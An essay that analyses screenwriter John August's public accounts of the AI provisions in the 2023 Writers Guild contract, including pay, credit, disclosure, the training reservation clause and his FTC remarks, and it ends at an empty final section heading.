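# John August's assessment of the AI provisions in the 2023 WGA contract

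## What August and the guild asked for before the deal, 2021 to September 2023

John August is a screenwriter who sat on the negotiating committee of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) in 2023, when the guild went on strike for 148 days and won its first contract terms on artificial intelligence (AI). *TV and film writers are fighting to save their jobs from AI* (Kelly, 2023), a CNN article, introduced him as the writer of *Big Fish*, *Charlie's Angels* and *Go*. He also co-hosts Scriptnotes, a podcast about screenwriting, and runs a small software company that makes Highland, a screenwriting app. He argued for the AI terms in public during the strike, explained and assessed them afterwards, and in 2026 co-chaired the committee that negotiated the next contract.

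The WGA is two allied unions, East and West, with about 11,500 striking members in 2023. About every three years, it negotiates a contract called the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA) with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. The MBA sets minimum pay for each kind of writing and the rules on credit. The 2020 MBA ran until 1 May 2023.

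### The contract terms at stake

When a studio hires a screenwriter, the script is normally a work for hire, so the studio owns the copyright. August once called this arrangement "weird legal judo". A novelist can refuse to license a book, but a screenwriter has to rely on what the guild has negotiated: minimum fees, residuals (payments when a company reuses a film or show), credit and a few other rights. Many of these depend on how the contract classifies a piece of writing, so the argument over AI was largely about definitions.

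*Literary material* is the writing that the MBA covers. In the WGA's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2020), it includes stories, treatments, screenplays, dialogue, sketches and outlines. The same article defines a writer as "a person" whom a company employs to write such material, and excludes any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of it. A chatbot was therefore unlikely to qualify as a writer even before 2023, though the drafters presumably didn't have software in mind.

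*Source material* is earlier work from outside the guild's jurisdiction that a script is based on, such as a novel, a produced play, or a script bought from a non-professional. It gets its own credit ("From a Novel by"). *Assigned material* is whatever the company gives the writer to work from. Some material is both, but under WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual*, a previous guild writer's draft can be assigned material but is not source material.

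Assigned material matters for pay. These were the minimums for a film costing $5 million or more in the last year of the 2020 contract:

| Work | Minimum fee |
| --- | --- |
| Screenplay, including treatment | $132,149 |
| Extra payment if the company supplied no material | $20,312 |
| Rewrite | $40,622 |
| Polish | $20,312 |

A writer who wrote an original treatment and screenplay earned at least $152,461, while one who rewrote an existing script could earn about a quarter of that.

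*Separated rights* are rights that the writer of an original story keeps even though the studio owns the copyright. For a feature film, according to WGA East's *Separated Rights*, they include the rights to publish the script and stage it as a play, payments for sequels, and a chance to buy back the script if nobody has produced it after five years. (Another part of the MBA covers payments for remakes.) A writer who works from a story that originated outside the guild's jurisdiction usually doesn't get these rights unless the new story is substantially different.

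If a studio generates a rough screenplay with AI and hires a writer to fix it, the writer may get the rewrite fee, a lesser credit and no separated rights if the generated text counts as earlier material. Screenwriters were describing this scenario in the first week of the strike. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023), it began with a prompt as short as "a heist movie set in Beijing". In a Vox interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Hollywood writers strike to keep AI out of their industry*, August said that AI output is "not source material, any more than a Wikipedia article is source material". He called this the crux of the negotiation.

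### How August came to the issue

August posted *My history with AI* (2023) on his website on 19 May, two and a half weeks into the strike. It recounts how, in August 2021, a friend introduced him to Amit Gupta, who was starting a company called Sudowrite and described it as "Photoshop for text". The product was a web page with a text box and buttons that rewrote or expanded what the user had typed. August found it primitive but close to magic. He then thought that it "could be really bad if used for evil", because companies with no qualms about replacing writers could do the same thing.

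His company then made a small investment in Sudowrite, which listed him as an advisor. This is a possible conflict of interest, since he later negotiated limits on AI in screenwriting while connected to a firm that sold AI to writers. August said the advisor title overstated his involvement and that he hadn't promoted the tool or used it after the first few weeks. He also said that neither he nor his company had ever "made a cent" from the investment, that his own apps contained none of Sudowrite's technology, and that, as far as he knew, Sudowrite hadn't trained on his books or scripts. He did not say whether his company still held the stake.

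The disclosure is fairly reassuring, because August made it himself in the middle of the strike and it's hard to see how the guild's proposal would have made him money. But the proposal did suit a company like Sudowrite better than a ban would have. The guild wanted to restrict how studios used AI and, according to The Markup's *The Writers Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023), was not trying to ban the technology completely.

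The second event came in June 2022, when Stephen Follows, a data scientist August had worked with before, invited him onto a podcast about an attempt to write a screenplay with an early version of OpenAI's GPT. August thought the scenes fell short of first-year film school work, but he was alarmed that Follows and his partner were working with a producer who had signed the guild's contract. This raised the questions of who would get the credit, who was the writer of record, and whether anyone could copyright the result. In early July he had his first calls with guild staff about how the existing rules would handle such a case.

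WGA West set up a board committee to study the question, and the committee recommended the proposal the guild took into negotiations. In November 2022, some members of the negotiating committee wondered whether it was too early, since OpenAI had just announced ChatGPT.

Others on the guild's side remembered the push coming from elsewhere. Former WGA East president Beau Willimon said at a festival panel during the strike that AI was not initially in the pattern of demands, the guild's list of bargaining aims, according to /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays*. Greg Iwinski, a member of the negotiating committee, said that writers had raised it at every meeting until the committee took it up. These accounts mostly fit August's, since he also describes AI as an addition to the list. But he was telling his own part of the story, and a fuller history would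 probably give members more of the credit.

### The proposal of 1 May 2023

As the old contract ran out, the WGA (2023) published a two-page sheet showing where the two sides stood. Most of it concerned money and staffing. The guild put the value of its proposals at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. AI took up one row near the end, with three demands for projects under the MBA:

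- AI can't write or rewrite literary material.
- AI output can't be source material.
- Companies can't use MBA-covered material to train AI, meaning to feed it into a system so that the system learns to produce new text.

August argued for this using what he and his colleagues called the "Nora Ephron Problem". In this example, somebody feeds the screenplays of Nora Ephron, the writer of *When Harry Met Sally*, into a system and generates a "new" script in her voice. If the studio holds the copyright to the scripts, the writer can't use copyright to stop the studio from doing this, and she may get nothing for a film that exists only because of her earlier ones. August had made the same point to Kelly without using the name, saying that writers worried about their scripts becoming "feeder material". By late September Bonyhady (2023), in *The AI 'Nora Ephron problem' is fast spreading*, was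 applying the label to workers well outside Hollywood.

A rule that AI text is neither literary material nor source material would make AI text less useful for cutting a writer's pay, but it would not keep writers' scripts out of the algorithm. August wrote as though it would do both, but a studio could still generate the imitation Ephron script. The training ban addresses that problem, but even the ban would bind only companies that sign the MBA, not an AI developer that got the scripts some other way. August did acknowledge that consent, credit and compensation for training material went well beyond the contract and would need new legal and ethical frameworks.

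Some people who supported the strike didn't support its AI demands. Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) called the strike "righteous" and nearly all of the guild's requests sensible, but not those about AI, which it discussed under a joking header about letting ChatGPT get rid of the boring parts.

### The studios' first answer

The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. August wrote that they "refused to make a counter", which isn't quite right. The guild used those words on its sheet for several other proposals, but for AI it listed the offer of meetings. In practice the difference is small, because the meetings wouldn't have committed either side to anything.

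August said the studios' negotiators described the technology as new and were not inclined to limit their future use of it. He called this "ominous and unacceptable". Iwinski gave the festival audience much the same account, and compared the studios to a man who explains having a can of gasoline by saying he might need it.

There is a reasonable case for the studios. Julie Plec, a co-creator of *The Vampire Diaries* who spoke for WGA West on the same panel, said she had compassion for executives who didn't want to cement rules for something they didn't yet understand. The tools of early 2023 also weren't good at writing. *Dopesick* creator Danny Strong called ChatGPT "a terrible writer" in the report that Fortune carried, though he added that this could change.

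August objected that if the guild dropped AI in 2023, its next chance to negotiate over it would come in 2026. ChatGPT's improvement over a few months had convinced him that this was too long to wait. "We can't spend three years stalling with committees," he wrote. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, the creator of *The Good Place* and another committee member, as saying that before 2026 the companies might just tell writers "we don't need you".

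Chris Keyser, who co-chaired the committee, gave a less speculative reason when August interviewed him on Scriptnotes after the strike. When the guild waits too long to ask for a change, Keyser said, the AMPTP replies that the provision is mature and that writers have been fine with it for several cycles. The guild had just been through this with streaming. It had meant to confront the issue in 2020, with August on the committee, but the pandemic took away the threat of a strike, and three years later the list of problems was longer. August's post also cites the 2007 strike over the internet as evidence that writers knew they had to deal with a technology before it became entrenched. This argument rests on how the studios bargain, so it holds even if AI scripts stay bad for years.

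### The Copyright Office and the August offer

On 17 May August represented WGA West at a US Copyright Office listening session on AI and audiovisual works. He published his opening remarks, which he described as a group effort with the guild's staff, in *AI and Copyright* (2023). In them he explained the purpose of the proposal more carefully than in his own post. The guild wanted to stop employers from using AI to lower writers' pay, take away their credit or, at the extreme, avoid hiring them at all. Separately, it wanted to stop companies from training AI on guild-covered scripts to make derivative works.

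The Copyright Office was a slightly odd place to make the case, since it doesn't write the MBA and stronger copyright in scripts would mostly help the studios that own them. August addressed this by telling the office that copyright began as a protection for authors, and asking it to remember "the human authors and not just the corporations who employ them".

On 11 August the studios gave the guild a new package, and on 22 August the AMPTP (2023) released the details to the press. The companies now confirmed that generative AI is not a person and so not a writer, and that its output is not literary material. If a company gave a writer unpublished AI text to work from, the text would not count as assigned material for pay or as source material for credit, and would not cause the writer to lose separated rights. The company would have to disclose that AI had produced the text, and could not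 require a writer to use AI.

In the AMPTP's example, if a company asked a writer to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay, the writer would get the fee for a screenplay with no assigned material instead of the rewrite fee. That removes most of the financial motive for the scenario writers had feared in May. The AMPTP added that this writer would be treated better than one given a script by a British writer working outside the MBA, which was correct under the guild's own definitions.

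The guild had proposed that AI not write or rewrite scripts, but the studios' offer would still have let them generate a script with AI as long as the writer who worked on it lost nothing. The studios offered nothing on AI training.

The guild sent the studios a revised AI proposal on 16 August, and the studios countered the next day. In an undated statement written after 18 August, the AMPTP (2023) claimed that "on many issues, AI among them, we are close", and complained that the guild had not replied when asked to name any remaining gaps. In *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023), a letter to members, the WGA negotiating committee acknowledged "real discussions" and movement on AI, but said the companies still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI. The AMPTP's claim was fair for pay and credit, but the sides were no closer on training than they had been in May.

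The strike had begun on 2 May. Negotiators reached a tentative agreement on 24 September, the 146th day of the strike. The law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* treats that as the end of the strike, but the WGA (2023) counted 148 days in its summary of the deal, which makes 26 September the last day.

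## The terms agreed in September 2023 and what August said they achieved

The AI terms of the September deal form a new Article 72 of the MBA, which takes up fewer than three pages of the Memorandum of Agreement (WGA, 2023). The guild's summaries and August's descriptions differ from the memorandum in a few places. The memorandum prevails over the summaries where they conflict.

August described the terms in public twice that autumn. On 4 October he represented the guild at a roundtable of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. In his opening remarks, which he posted on his website as *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI* (August, 2023), he called the new protections "groundbreaking". He and his co-host Craig Mazin also went through the whole contract in *Scriptnotes, Episode 613* (August and Mazin, 2023), the podcast's first regular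 episode after the strike. Mazin, who created *Chernobyl*, was not on the negotiating committee.

On the podcast, August sorted the AI gains into "two buckets". The first covered writers' daily work: how the contract treats AI text, whether a studio has to disclose it, and whether a studio can make a writer use AI. The second covered the possible use of existing scripts for AI training, an issue on which both sides mostly reserved their rights.

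### AI is not a writer

Article 72 begins by defining generative AI as AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material". It gives ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and Dall-E as examples, and treats "traditional AI", such as the software behind visual effects, as a separate category.

Under the agreed terms, as in the studios' August 2023 offer, AI is not a writer and its output is not literary material. The article applies this to "this or any prior MBA", which prevents a dispute about scripts generated before the deal. August told the FTC that AI output is "not equivalent to human writing for the purposes of our contract", which is accurate, including the limit to the contract's purposes.

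Because the definition says AI is not a writer, a studio also can't count it toward the deal's minimum staffing for television, a consequence August didn't mention. A studio that orders a season generally has to hire at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more, unless one writer writes every episode, according to WGA's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Keeping AI out of these places may protect more television writers' jobs than anything else in Article 72.

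### Rewriting an AI screenplay

The main protection also follows the offer made in August. When a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells them to base a script on it, the company must disclose where the text came from, and the text can't reduce the writer's pay, credit or separated rights. John August listed the classifications on the podcast and told writers that the AI text was therefore "not your problem".

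The memorandum works through a rewrite of an AI-generated screenplay, the case the AMPTP had described in August 2023. It gives no dollar amounts, but they can be calculated for a film costing $5 million or more in the contract's first year. The guild's FAQ gives $191,902 as twice the minimum for a screenplay without a treatment, so the minimum is $95,951. The deal raised the other 2020 fees by 5%, which makes the minimum for a rewrite about $42,653 and the extra payment for a writer who gets no assigned material about $21,328.

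| | If the AI text counts as an earlier script | Under Article 72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum pay | $42,653 (rewrite) | $117,279 (screenplay plus extra payment) |
| Credit | AI text may count as source material | AI text is not source material |
| Separated rights | Usually none, unless the new story is substantially different | Writer remains eligible |

The difference in pay is $74,626. For comparison, Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites an average wage of $136,690 for writers in the film and video industry in 2022. The middle column shows the outcome writers feared, not a settled reading of the old contract, because the guild could have argued before 2023 that AI text had no standing under the MBA.

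If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's script, the second writer gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, and the first writer's draft counts towards credit as usual. So the AI draft doesn't count under the contract, and the first human to work on it is the first writer.

In the memorandum's other example, a company supplies an AI-generated story and hires a writer to turn it into a teleplay. The company has to pay the minimum for both story and teleplay. On a feature-length streaming project with a budget of at least $30 million, that meant $100,000 instead of $65,587.

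All of these figures are minimums. If a screenwriter normally gets $500,000 for a first draft, a studio could offer them much less to fix a generated one and still comply with Article 72, as long as it paid at least $117,279. Writers who earn well above the minimum would have to rely on their agents to stop this.

### AI text that somebody has already published

The protection covers only AI text that "has not been previously published or exploited". The FAQ includes this limit, but the WGA's shorter summary leaves it out, as August did both times.

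Adam Conover, a comedian on the negotiating committee, gave the example in The Guardian's *How Hollywood writers triumphed over AI* of a studio that generates a 100,000-word novel with ChatGPT and then asks a writer to adapt it for a lower fee. "We're not allowing that," he said. He is right if the novel is unpublished. If the studio publishes it first, the writer has to rely on a separate promise that the company won't publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". The guild would then have to show why the company published the book.

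The promise also binds only the company. If a stranger self-publishes an AI-written novel and a studio buys the film rights, the studio doesn't seem to have evaded anything. August told the FTC that authors were finding AI-generated imitations of their work on Amazon, so such books already existed.

The writer would lose less money here than in the rewrite example, because she would still earn the full screenplay minimum for adapting a novel. She would presumably lose the $21,328 extra payment, and she could also lose the separated rights if the novel counted as source material.

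### Disclosure and how to prove a breach

August told podcast listeners that if a studio gives a writer something AI generated, the studio has to say so. The guild's summary is broader, covering "any materials" that AI generated or that incorporate AI text, and the WGA's current guidance page, *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same wording. The contract is narrower than either description, requiring disclosure when a company both gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. An executive who asks ChatGPT for notes on a draft and forwards them may not have to disclose anything.

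The duty is quite strict in another respect, because it doesn't depend on what the company knows. Article 72 contains no "knowingly" or "to the best of its knowledge". If a producer passes off an AI-generated outline as their own and the studio forwards it in good faith, the studio has still failed to disclose under the article's plain wording.

The guild would still have to prove that AI wrote the text, and I think this is the weakest part of the arrangement. John Rogers, a WGA West board member who had studied AI for the guild, said in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry* that studios must disclose AI text so that they can't undermine writers' pay. A writer who doesn't know that a draft came from AI can't claim the first writer's fee. A studio that hid this would save money and hold most of the evidence. Article 72 doesn't require companies to keep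 records of AI use and sets no penalty of its own.

The guild has some ways to find out. It kept its right under federal labour law to request information it needs to enforce the article, although somebody has to suspect a breach first. Hiding the origin of a whole screenplay would be harder than hiding the origin of an outline, because the company has to notify every participating writer about proposed credits, and people would ask who wrote the first draft.

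Each company also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss the company's current and planned use of generative AI. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements. In May the studios had offered only annual meetings. The guild might learn at the meetings about practices that no individual writer would see. August mentioned neither the meetings nor the problem of proof in his two accounts.

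### When a writer may use AI

August told both audiences that studios can't force writers to use AI tools, which is slightly too broad. A company can't require a writer to use a program that generates written material, such as ChatGPT, but it can require one that doesn't, such as a plagiarism checker.

Mazin went further and said that writers can't be required to "incorporate AI", which August didn't dispute, but the contract doesn't provide this. Its main protection applies only when a company has instructed a writer to work from AI text. A studio can't make a writer use ChatGPT, but it can offer her a job rewriting what ChatGPT produced, and she can avoid the text only by turning the job down.

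August also left out that writers must get the company's consent before using generative AI and follow the company's policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the script. The guild's summary does mention the consent requirement.

The omission hardly mattered at the FTC, where the subject was public policy, but it mattered more on a podcast for screenwriters, because a writer who secretly uses ChatGPT breaks the contract and may also lose some of its protection. Article 72 guarantees that a script written with AI counts as literary material if the company consented to the AI use. It doesn't cover use without consent, so a studio could argue that the generated passages aren't literary material.

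Rogers presented the consent rule as the guild "being open to the future", and added that every writer he knew loathed AI. But the rule gives studios a veto they had good reason to want, which may be why August didn't list it among the gains.

### Whether AI can "rewrite us"

August's boldest claim in his FTC remarks was that "AI cannot rewrite us". The guild wrote in its summary that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", which repeats its demand of 1 May almost word for word. Conover told The Guardian that studios cannot use AI to write scripts or edit those a writer has already written.

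Like the August offer, Article 72 does not stop a studio from generating a hundred scripts with AI, or from filming one of them without hiring a writer.

August's phrase is true by definition. He derived it from the rule that AI is not a writer, and if AI output is never literary material, AI can't "rewrite" anything in the contract's sense. He is also right that AI can't compete with a human writer for credit. But someone at the FTC who didn't know what "literary material" means would probably have understood his phrase as a ban.

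The difference matters most when AI revises a human's script. Suppose a writer delivers a screenplay, and the studio has a chatbot revise it, then hires a second writer to work from the result. The studio has to disclose the AI text to the second writer. But the first writer's screenplay is ordinary assigned material, so the second writer presumably gets only the rewrite minimum, as they would have without the chatbot. The first writer keeps any credit due for the script but may have lost a paid revision. Another part of the deal helps a little by guaranteeing a second paid step to writers who get 200% of the minimum or less for a first draft. So Article 72 removes most of the financial gain from generating a first draft with AI, but much less of the gain from using AI for later drafts.

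The contract doesn't ban AI tools, so the main objection from outside the industry doesn't apply to Article 72 as stated. In a report by Jake Coyle of the Associated Press, Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that banning productive tools means "consigning ourselves to stagnation". A weaker version of the objection does apply, because the contract can give studios less reason to use AI. If an AI draft saved a writer half the work, the studio would still owe the full minimum, and the writer would get the benefit of the saved time.

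Whether that's a flaw depends on who should benefit from the technology. Salvaggio (2023), in *What the WGA Contract Tells Us About Workers Navigating AI*, welcomed the terms as an example of society choosing how to apply a technology. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who studies technological change, called them a "fantastic win for writers" in The Guardian's article.

### The directors' deal and the lessons for other workers

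Mazin said the WGA's AI language was "markedly stronger" than what the Directors Guild of America had secured in June, when it reached a deal without a strike. Fortune (2023) reported that that deal confirmed that AI is not a person and that generative AI "cannot replace the duties performed by members".

The writers were not the first Hollywood guild to get AI terms from the studios, so "groundbreaking" slightly overstates what they achieved. Meyer's (2023) headline, *Humans win the first big AI labor dispute*, is easier to defend because the writers had to strike for their terms. Mazin was right about the detail, because Article 72 specifies what happens to pay, credit and separated rights and shows how to apply the rules. But the directors' one sentence addresses replacement more directly than anything in Article 72.

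August said on the podcast that he had been talking to other labour organisations. He said the contract tried to establish two principles for workers everywhere: employers can't use AI to replace a human worker, and they can't use it to lower wages or worsen working conditions. He added that the details would differ by industry and that it was "hard to make absolutes".

The contract supports the principle about wages well, at least for writers near the minimum. It does less to support the principle about replacement, because Article 72 determines what a studio owes a writer it hires but doesn't require it to hire one. The staffing rules require studios to hire writers for television series, but there are no equivalent rules for feature films.

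Other workers may also find the method hard to copy, although Tech Brew's *The WGA contract could be a blueprint for workers* (2023) reported that some experts and labour leaders saw the deal as a model. The MBA already tied a writer's pay and credit to the status of earlier material, so the guild could protect both by denying that status to AI text. A salaried copywriter or a freelance illustrator usually has no such rules to amend. August acknowledged part of this at the FTC. He said that most writers and artists in the country have no union, and he credited the gains to a strong union that had successfully held a strike of nearly five months.

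David Gunkel, a media scholar whom Coyle interviewed, expected writers and studios to keep experimenting with AI and to revisit these questions "again and again". The contract ran until 1 May 2026, so they would have to return to them within three years.

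## What August said the contract left open, September and October 2023

The ban on training was the least successful of the three AI demands the WGA had listed on 1 May. The guild got a clause that lets it argue that training is already banned, rather than a ban itself. In *Entering the Post-Strike Era*, the Scriptnotes episode about the deal, August and Mazin (2023) both treated the question as unsettled, and August was more cautious about this part of the contract than about the parts he counted as won.

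### The reservation clause

The clause is two sentences long. In the first, the guild and the studios acknowledge that the law on generative AI is unsettled, and "each party is reserving all rights relating thereto unless otherwise expressly addressed" in Article 72. Under the second, which gives an example, nothing in the article stops a writer who has kept "reserved rights under Article 16.B.", or the WGA on that writer's behalf, from claiming that using the writer's material to train or develop generative AI falls within those rights and "is not otherwise permitted under applicable law".

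A reservation of rights preserves a claim without deciding whether it is valid. The guild had good reason to want one because it had asked for a ban on training and then signed a contract without it. A studio could have told a judge or an arbitrator that the guild had sought this restriction and failed to get it. The clause makes that argument much harder. It also makes it harder for a studio to claim that Article 72, which covers other uses of AI in some detail, lists every limit the guild can enforce.

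But the clause gives writers no right they didn't have before. A studio doesn't have to ask them, pay them or tell them before it trains a system on their scripts. Both sides reserved their rights, so the studios can still argue that they may do what they like with scripts they own. If a studio had started training the day after the deal, the guild would have had to bring a case, and the studio could have continued unless ordered to stop.

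The example's wording also requires the writer to prove both that training falls within the rights they kept and that no other law permits it. A studio that lost on the first point could still rely on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

### How people read it

The guild reserved the right to argue that something in the older contract or in copyright law prohibits the use of literary material to train AI. Some readers thought writers had won much more. Oliver Mayer, who heads dramatic writing at the University of Southern California's School of Dramatic Arts, told LAist that it was "existential" to have won the argument that companies can't have writers train AI. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the guild had reserved "the right to prohibit" the use of literary material for training, which would be a veto.

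The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* described the terms more closely, but extended the example to "any writer" and left out the condition about Article 16.B, which covers only television. The WGA's own summary probably encouraged the broad readings. It reserved the union's right to assert that training on writers' material "is prohibited by MBA or other law", but omitted the studios' matching reservation and Article 16.B.

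One outlet did notice the ambiguity. For VICE's *The Hollywood Writers’ Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI*, a reporter asked the guild whether scripts were now off limits for training or whether it could merely contest their use. The guild didn't immediately reply. (The article's quotation from the clause has an ellipsis where the Article 16.B condition should be.)

Coyle (2023), in *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles*, reported that the deal did not prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they own, and that the guild had left the matter to the legal system. Mazin likewise said on the podcast that the two sides had "punted" the question to the courts.

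The text supports Coyle and Mazin, though the guild could still try to find a prohibition elsewhere in the MBA. John Rogers, the WGA West board member, described the result fairly when he told LAist that if a studio tried it, the guild would "pursue everything available to us under current copyright law". The media executive Barry Diller, whom Coyle quotes, said more harshly that the writers had ended up with "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". He was wrong about pay and credit. He was closer to right about the training clause, but preserving a claim has some value if the claim is strong.

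### Can separated rights reach training?

August put this issue in the second of his "two buckets". He said the studios control the copyright in a "huge trove" of scripts, which they could use to train their own models, but writers "hold back certain rights", called separated rights. Neither side gave up its claims in the 2023 deal, so he said the courts might settle the matter within a couple of years.

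This describes the clause accurately, but the reasoning about separated rights is doubtful. August said these rights govern "reuse and remakes and other things". For films, a different part of the MBA covers remakes, and nobody had decided whether the "other things" include training.

In television the argument is quite strong. According to the WGA's guide to television separated rights, the company gets certain television rights, some of them for a limited time, and the writer owns everything else. The guide's list of the writer's rights includes stage, film, publishing and merchandising, and ends with "Other rights now known or known in the future". The right to train a language model is a plausible example of one that nobody had in mind when the parties wrote the rule.

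The full contract text that the WGA published in 2020 also helps these writers. If the copyright in a television film or show also covers the script, the owner holds the writer's reserved rights "in trust" for the writer, and the company agrees to assign those rights formally on request. A writer in this position could claim to own part of what the studio says it owns. The studio would presumably answer that training is just an internal use of its own scripts, or part of making television, rather than a separate right like staging a play.

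However, this argument is available to a fairly small group of writers:

| Writer | What the MBA leaves them | Prospects for a training claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creator of an original series, or writer of an original television film | All rights beyond the company's television rights, unless the company buys them | Plausible |
| Writer of an episode of an established series | Extra payments for certain uses, but the company owns all rights | Poor |
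| Writer of an original film | Mainly publication and stage rights, plus sequel payments | Weak, because there is no catch-all category |
| Writer of an adaptation | Usually no separated rights | Poor |

On a long-running show, the claim would therefore rest mainly on the pilot and the material that established the series. The studio may have bought the reserved rights even to that material. If it pays the writer at least the "upset price", a figure well above the minimum, it can negotiate to buy those rights, but only through a separate agreement and for a separate payment.

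The argument offers little to film writers, as August's career shows. *Big Fish* was based on a novel, *Charlie's Angels* was based on a television series, and *Aladdin*, which the FTC (2023) also listed among his credits, is a remake, so he probably has no separated rights in those three. Even for an original film, WGA's *Theatrical Separated Rights* lists nothing like television's "all other rights". The guild could still make a claim for film writers, because the first sentence of the clause reserves all rights, but it would need a different legal basis.

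### Mazin's case for bargaining

Mazin doubted that the guild could win in court, since it would be "basically arguing that they can't scrape their own copyrighted material". He agreed with August that separated rights were the place to work this out, saying, "We'll have more success there than we will in a court." His reason, unlike August's, was that the guild had negotiated those rights and so could negotiate more.

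He was probably right, at least for the film and episode writers who have little legal basis to sue. A court can only interpret the rights a writer already has, but a new contract could require studios to pay every credited writer when they use a script for training. It could also set how the money is split among a film's writers, which a lawsuit over one script might never address.

But the guild had just tried bargaining, with a strike behind it, and had won only a reservation of rights. Mazin himself thought it would have been "nearly impossible" to get the studios to give up training on their own scripts. A share of the proceeds might be easier to win than a ban, because the studios could still train on the scripts.

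The unresolved claim may also help in negotiations. A studio that sells scripts to an AI company has to assure the buyer that it owns the rights, and a possible claim by the writers makes this assurance riskier. If the guild sued early and lost, it would no longer have that advantage. So there was a case for waiting, and the 2026 contract did add requirements for companies that license scripts, according to WGA's *Know Your Rights*.

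### The companies that never signed

August named a second limit, which applies however the clause is read. He told podcast listeners that the companies "really doing AI" were Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, and that they "are not parties to this contract at all". He repeated the point to the FTC a few days after the strike, naming Google instead of Microsoft.

The same limit would have applied to the guild's proposed ban. If OpenAI copied a screenplay from a website, the writer or the studio would have to rely on copyright law or on some new rule. (The division between studios and AI companies wasn't perfectly clean, since Amazon and Apple make shows under the MBA and also develop AI. But the contract presumably binds only the parts of those companies that signed it.)

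August concluded that writers and studios would be allies in some disputes and opponents in others. They shared an interest in stopping outsiders from using scripts without permission. Rogers called this a "weird alignment" in his LAist interview and said that ChatGPT and similar systems had violated the studios' copyright by scraping scripts. JT Allen, a guild captain at the Warner Bros. lot, gave the example of a rival studio running all of *Barbie* through an AI system and coming out with "Gigi".

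The alliance ends when the studio wants to train a model, or when an AI company offers to pay for the scripts. The studio then has a reason to allow the training, while the writer wants a veto or a share of the money. Even against an outsider, the studio usually decides whether to sue, because it owns the copyright. Under the MBA, if a television writer with reserved rights sues for infringement and needs the copyright owner in the case, the owner has agreed to join, provided that the writer covers its costs and risks. Film writers have no similar promise if their studio prefers a licensing deal to a lawsuit.

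### August's remarks to the FTC

August took these concerns to the FTC roundtable on 4 October. He was the first of twelve speakers on the agenda. The others included novelists, concept artists, a musicians' union official and representatives of voice actors and models. The agenda listed no studio or AI developer to argue the other side. August's remarks are best read as the guild's position as well as his own, because he prepared them with three guild staff members.

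August's strongest claim was that large language models had "scraped massive volumes of data including our words" without authorization, attribution or compensation for training. "This is theft, not fair use," he said. Such language was common among writers at the time. Two weeks earlier, 17 authors had sued OpenAI over what they called "systematic theft on a massive scale", as Coyle reported. One of them, Douglas Preston, also spoke at the roundtable.

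August had told the FTC moments earlier that studios hold the copyright in screenwriters' scripts, so if scraping is theft, as he claimed, the main legal victims are the studios rather than the writers. He dealt with this by saying that both copyright and "our own contractual rights" protect the work, which takes the argument back to separated rights.

The AI companies respond that training is fair use because a model learns patterns from a text without republishing it, much as a screenwriter learns by reading screenplays. In fair use cases, US courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on the work's market.

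In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled largely for the AI companies on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since AI text could flood the market for human work. Neither ruling binds other courts, so the question was still open going into 2026. August had presented the question as settled before the courts had decided it, and the first rulings on books went mostly against him.

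His argument about competition has held up better. He asked the FTC to think of writers and artists as "tiny businesses", each distinguished in the market by its style and voice. If asked to write "in the style of" a particular writer, a chatbot will try to do so without that writer's consent. Copyright doesn't generally protect a style, which is presumably why August turned to competition law. Citing a suggestion by FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, he said such imitation could be an unfair method of competition because it uses "stolen goods" to undercut a seller's price and confuses buyers.

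The part about stolen goods depends on the fair-use question. The part about confusion doesn't, because a fake book under a real author's name misleads buyers however the developer trained the model. The confusion argument fits screenplays less well, because a studio that orders an imitation Nora Ephron script knows she didn't write it. The harm there is the lower price, which is close to the market harm that Chhabria later thought could defeat a fair-use defence.

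August also argued that consumers have an interest in knowing where a work comes from. They expect to know the origin of products "from electronics to organic eggs", he said, and would probably want the same for AI. The WGA contract requires disclosure to writers but not to audiences.

August's best reason for wanting public policy as well as contracts was that most artists have no union. If they really are tiny businesses, they also can't easily bargain collectively as the guild does, because independent sellers who agree on prices can break antitrust law. But August didn't propose a specific rule. He asked only for "careful oversight" of intellectual property, transparency and competition.

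Other speakers wanted more. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FTC roundtable on generative AI and the creative economy* (2023), participants asked the FTC to begin making rules and to support federal legislation where necessary. They also wanted AI companies to get creators' permission in advance, instead of leaving creators to opt out. FTC chair Lina Khan said there was no "AI exemption" from existing laws on unfair competition and deception. Those laws could help with fake books and misleading labels, but the FTC has no power to decide whether training infringes copyright.

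## How the terms held and what August negotiated next, 2024 to 2026

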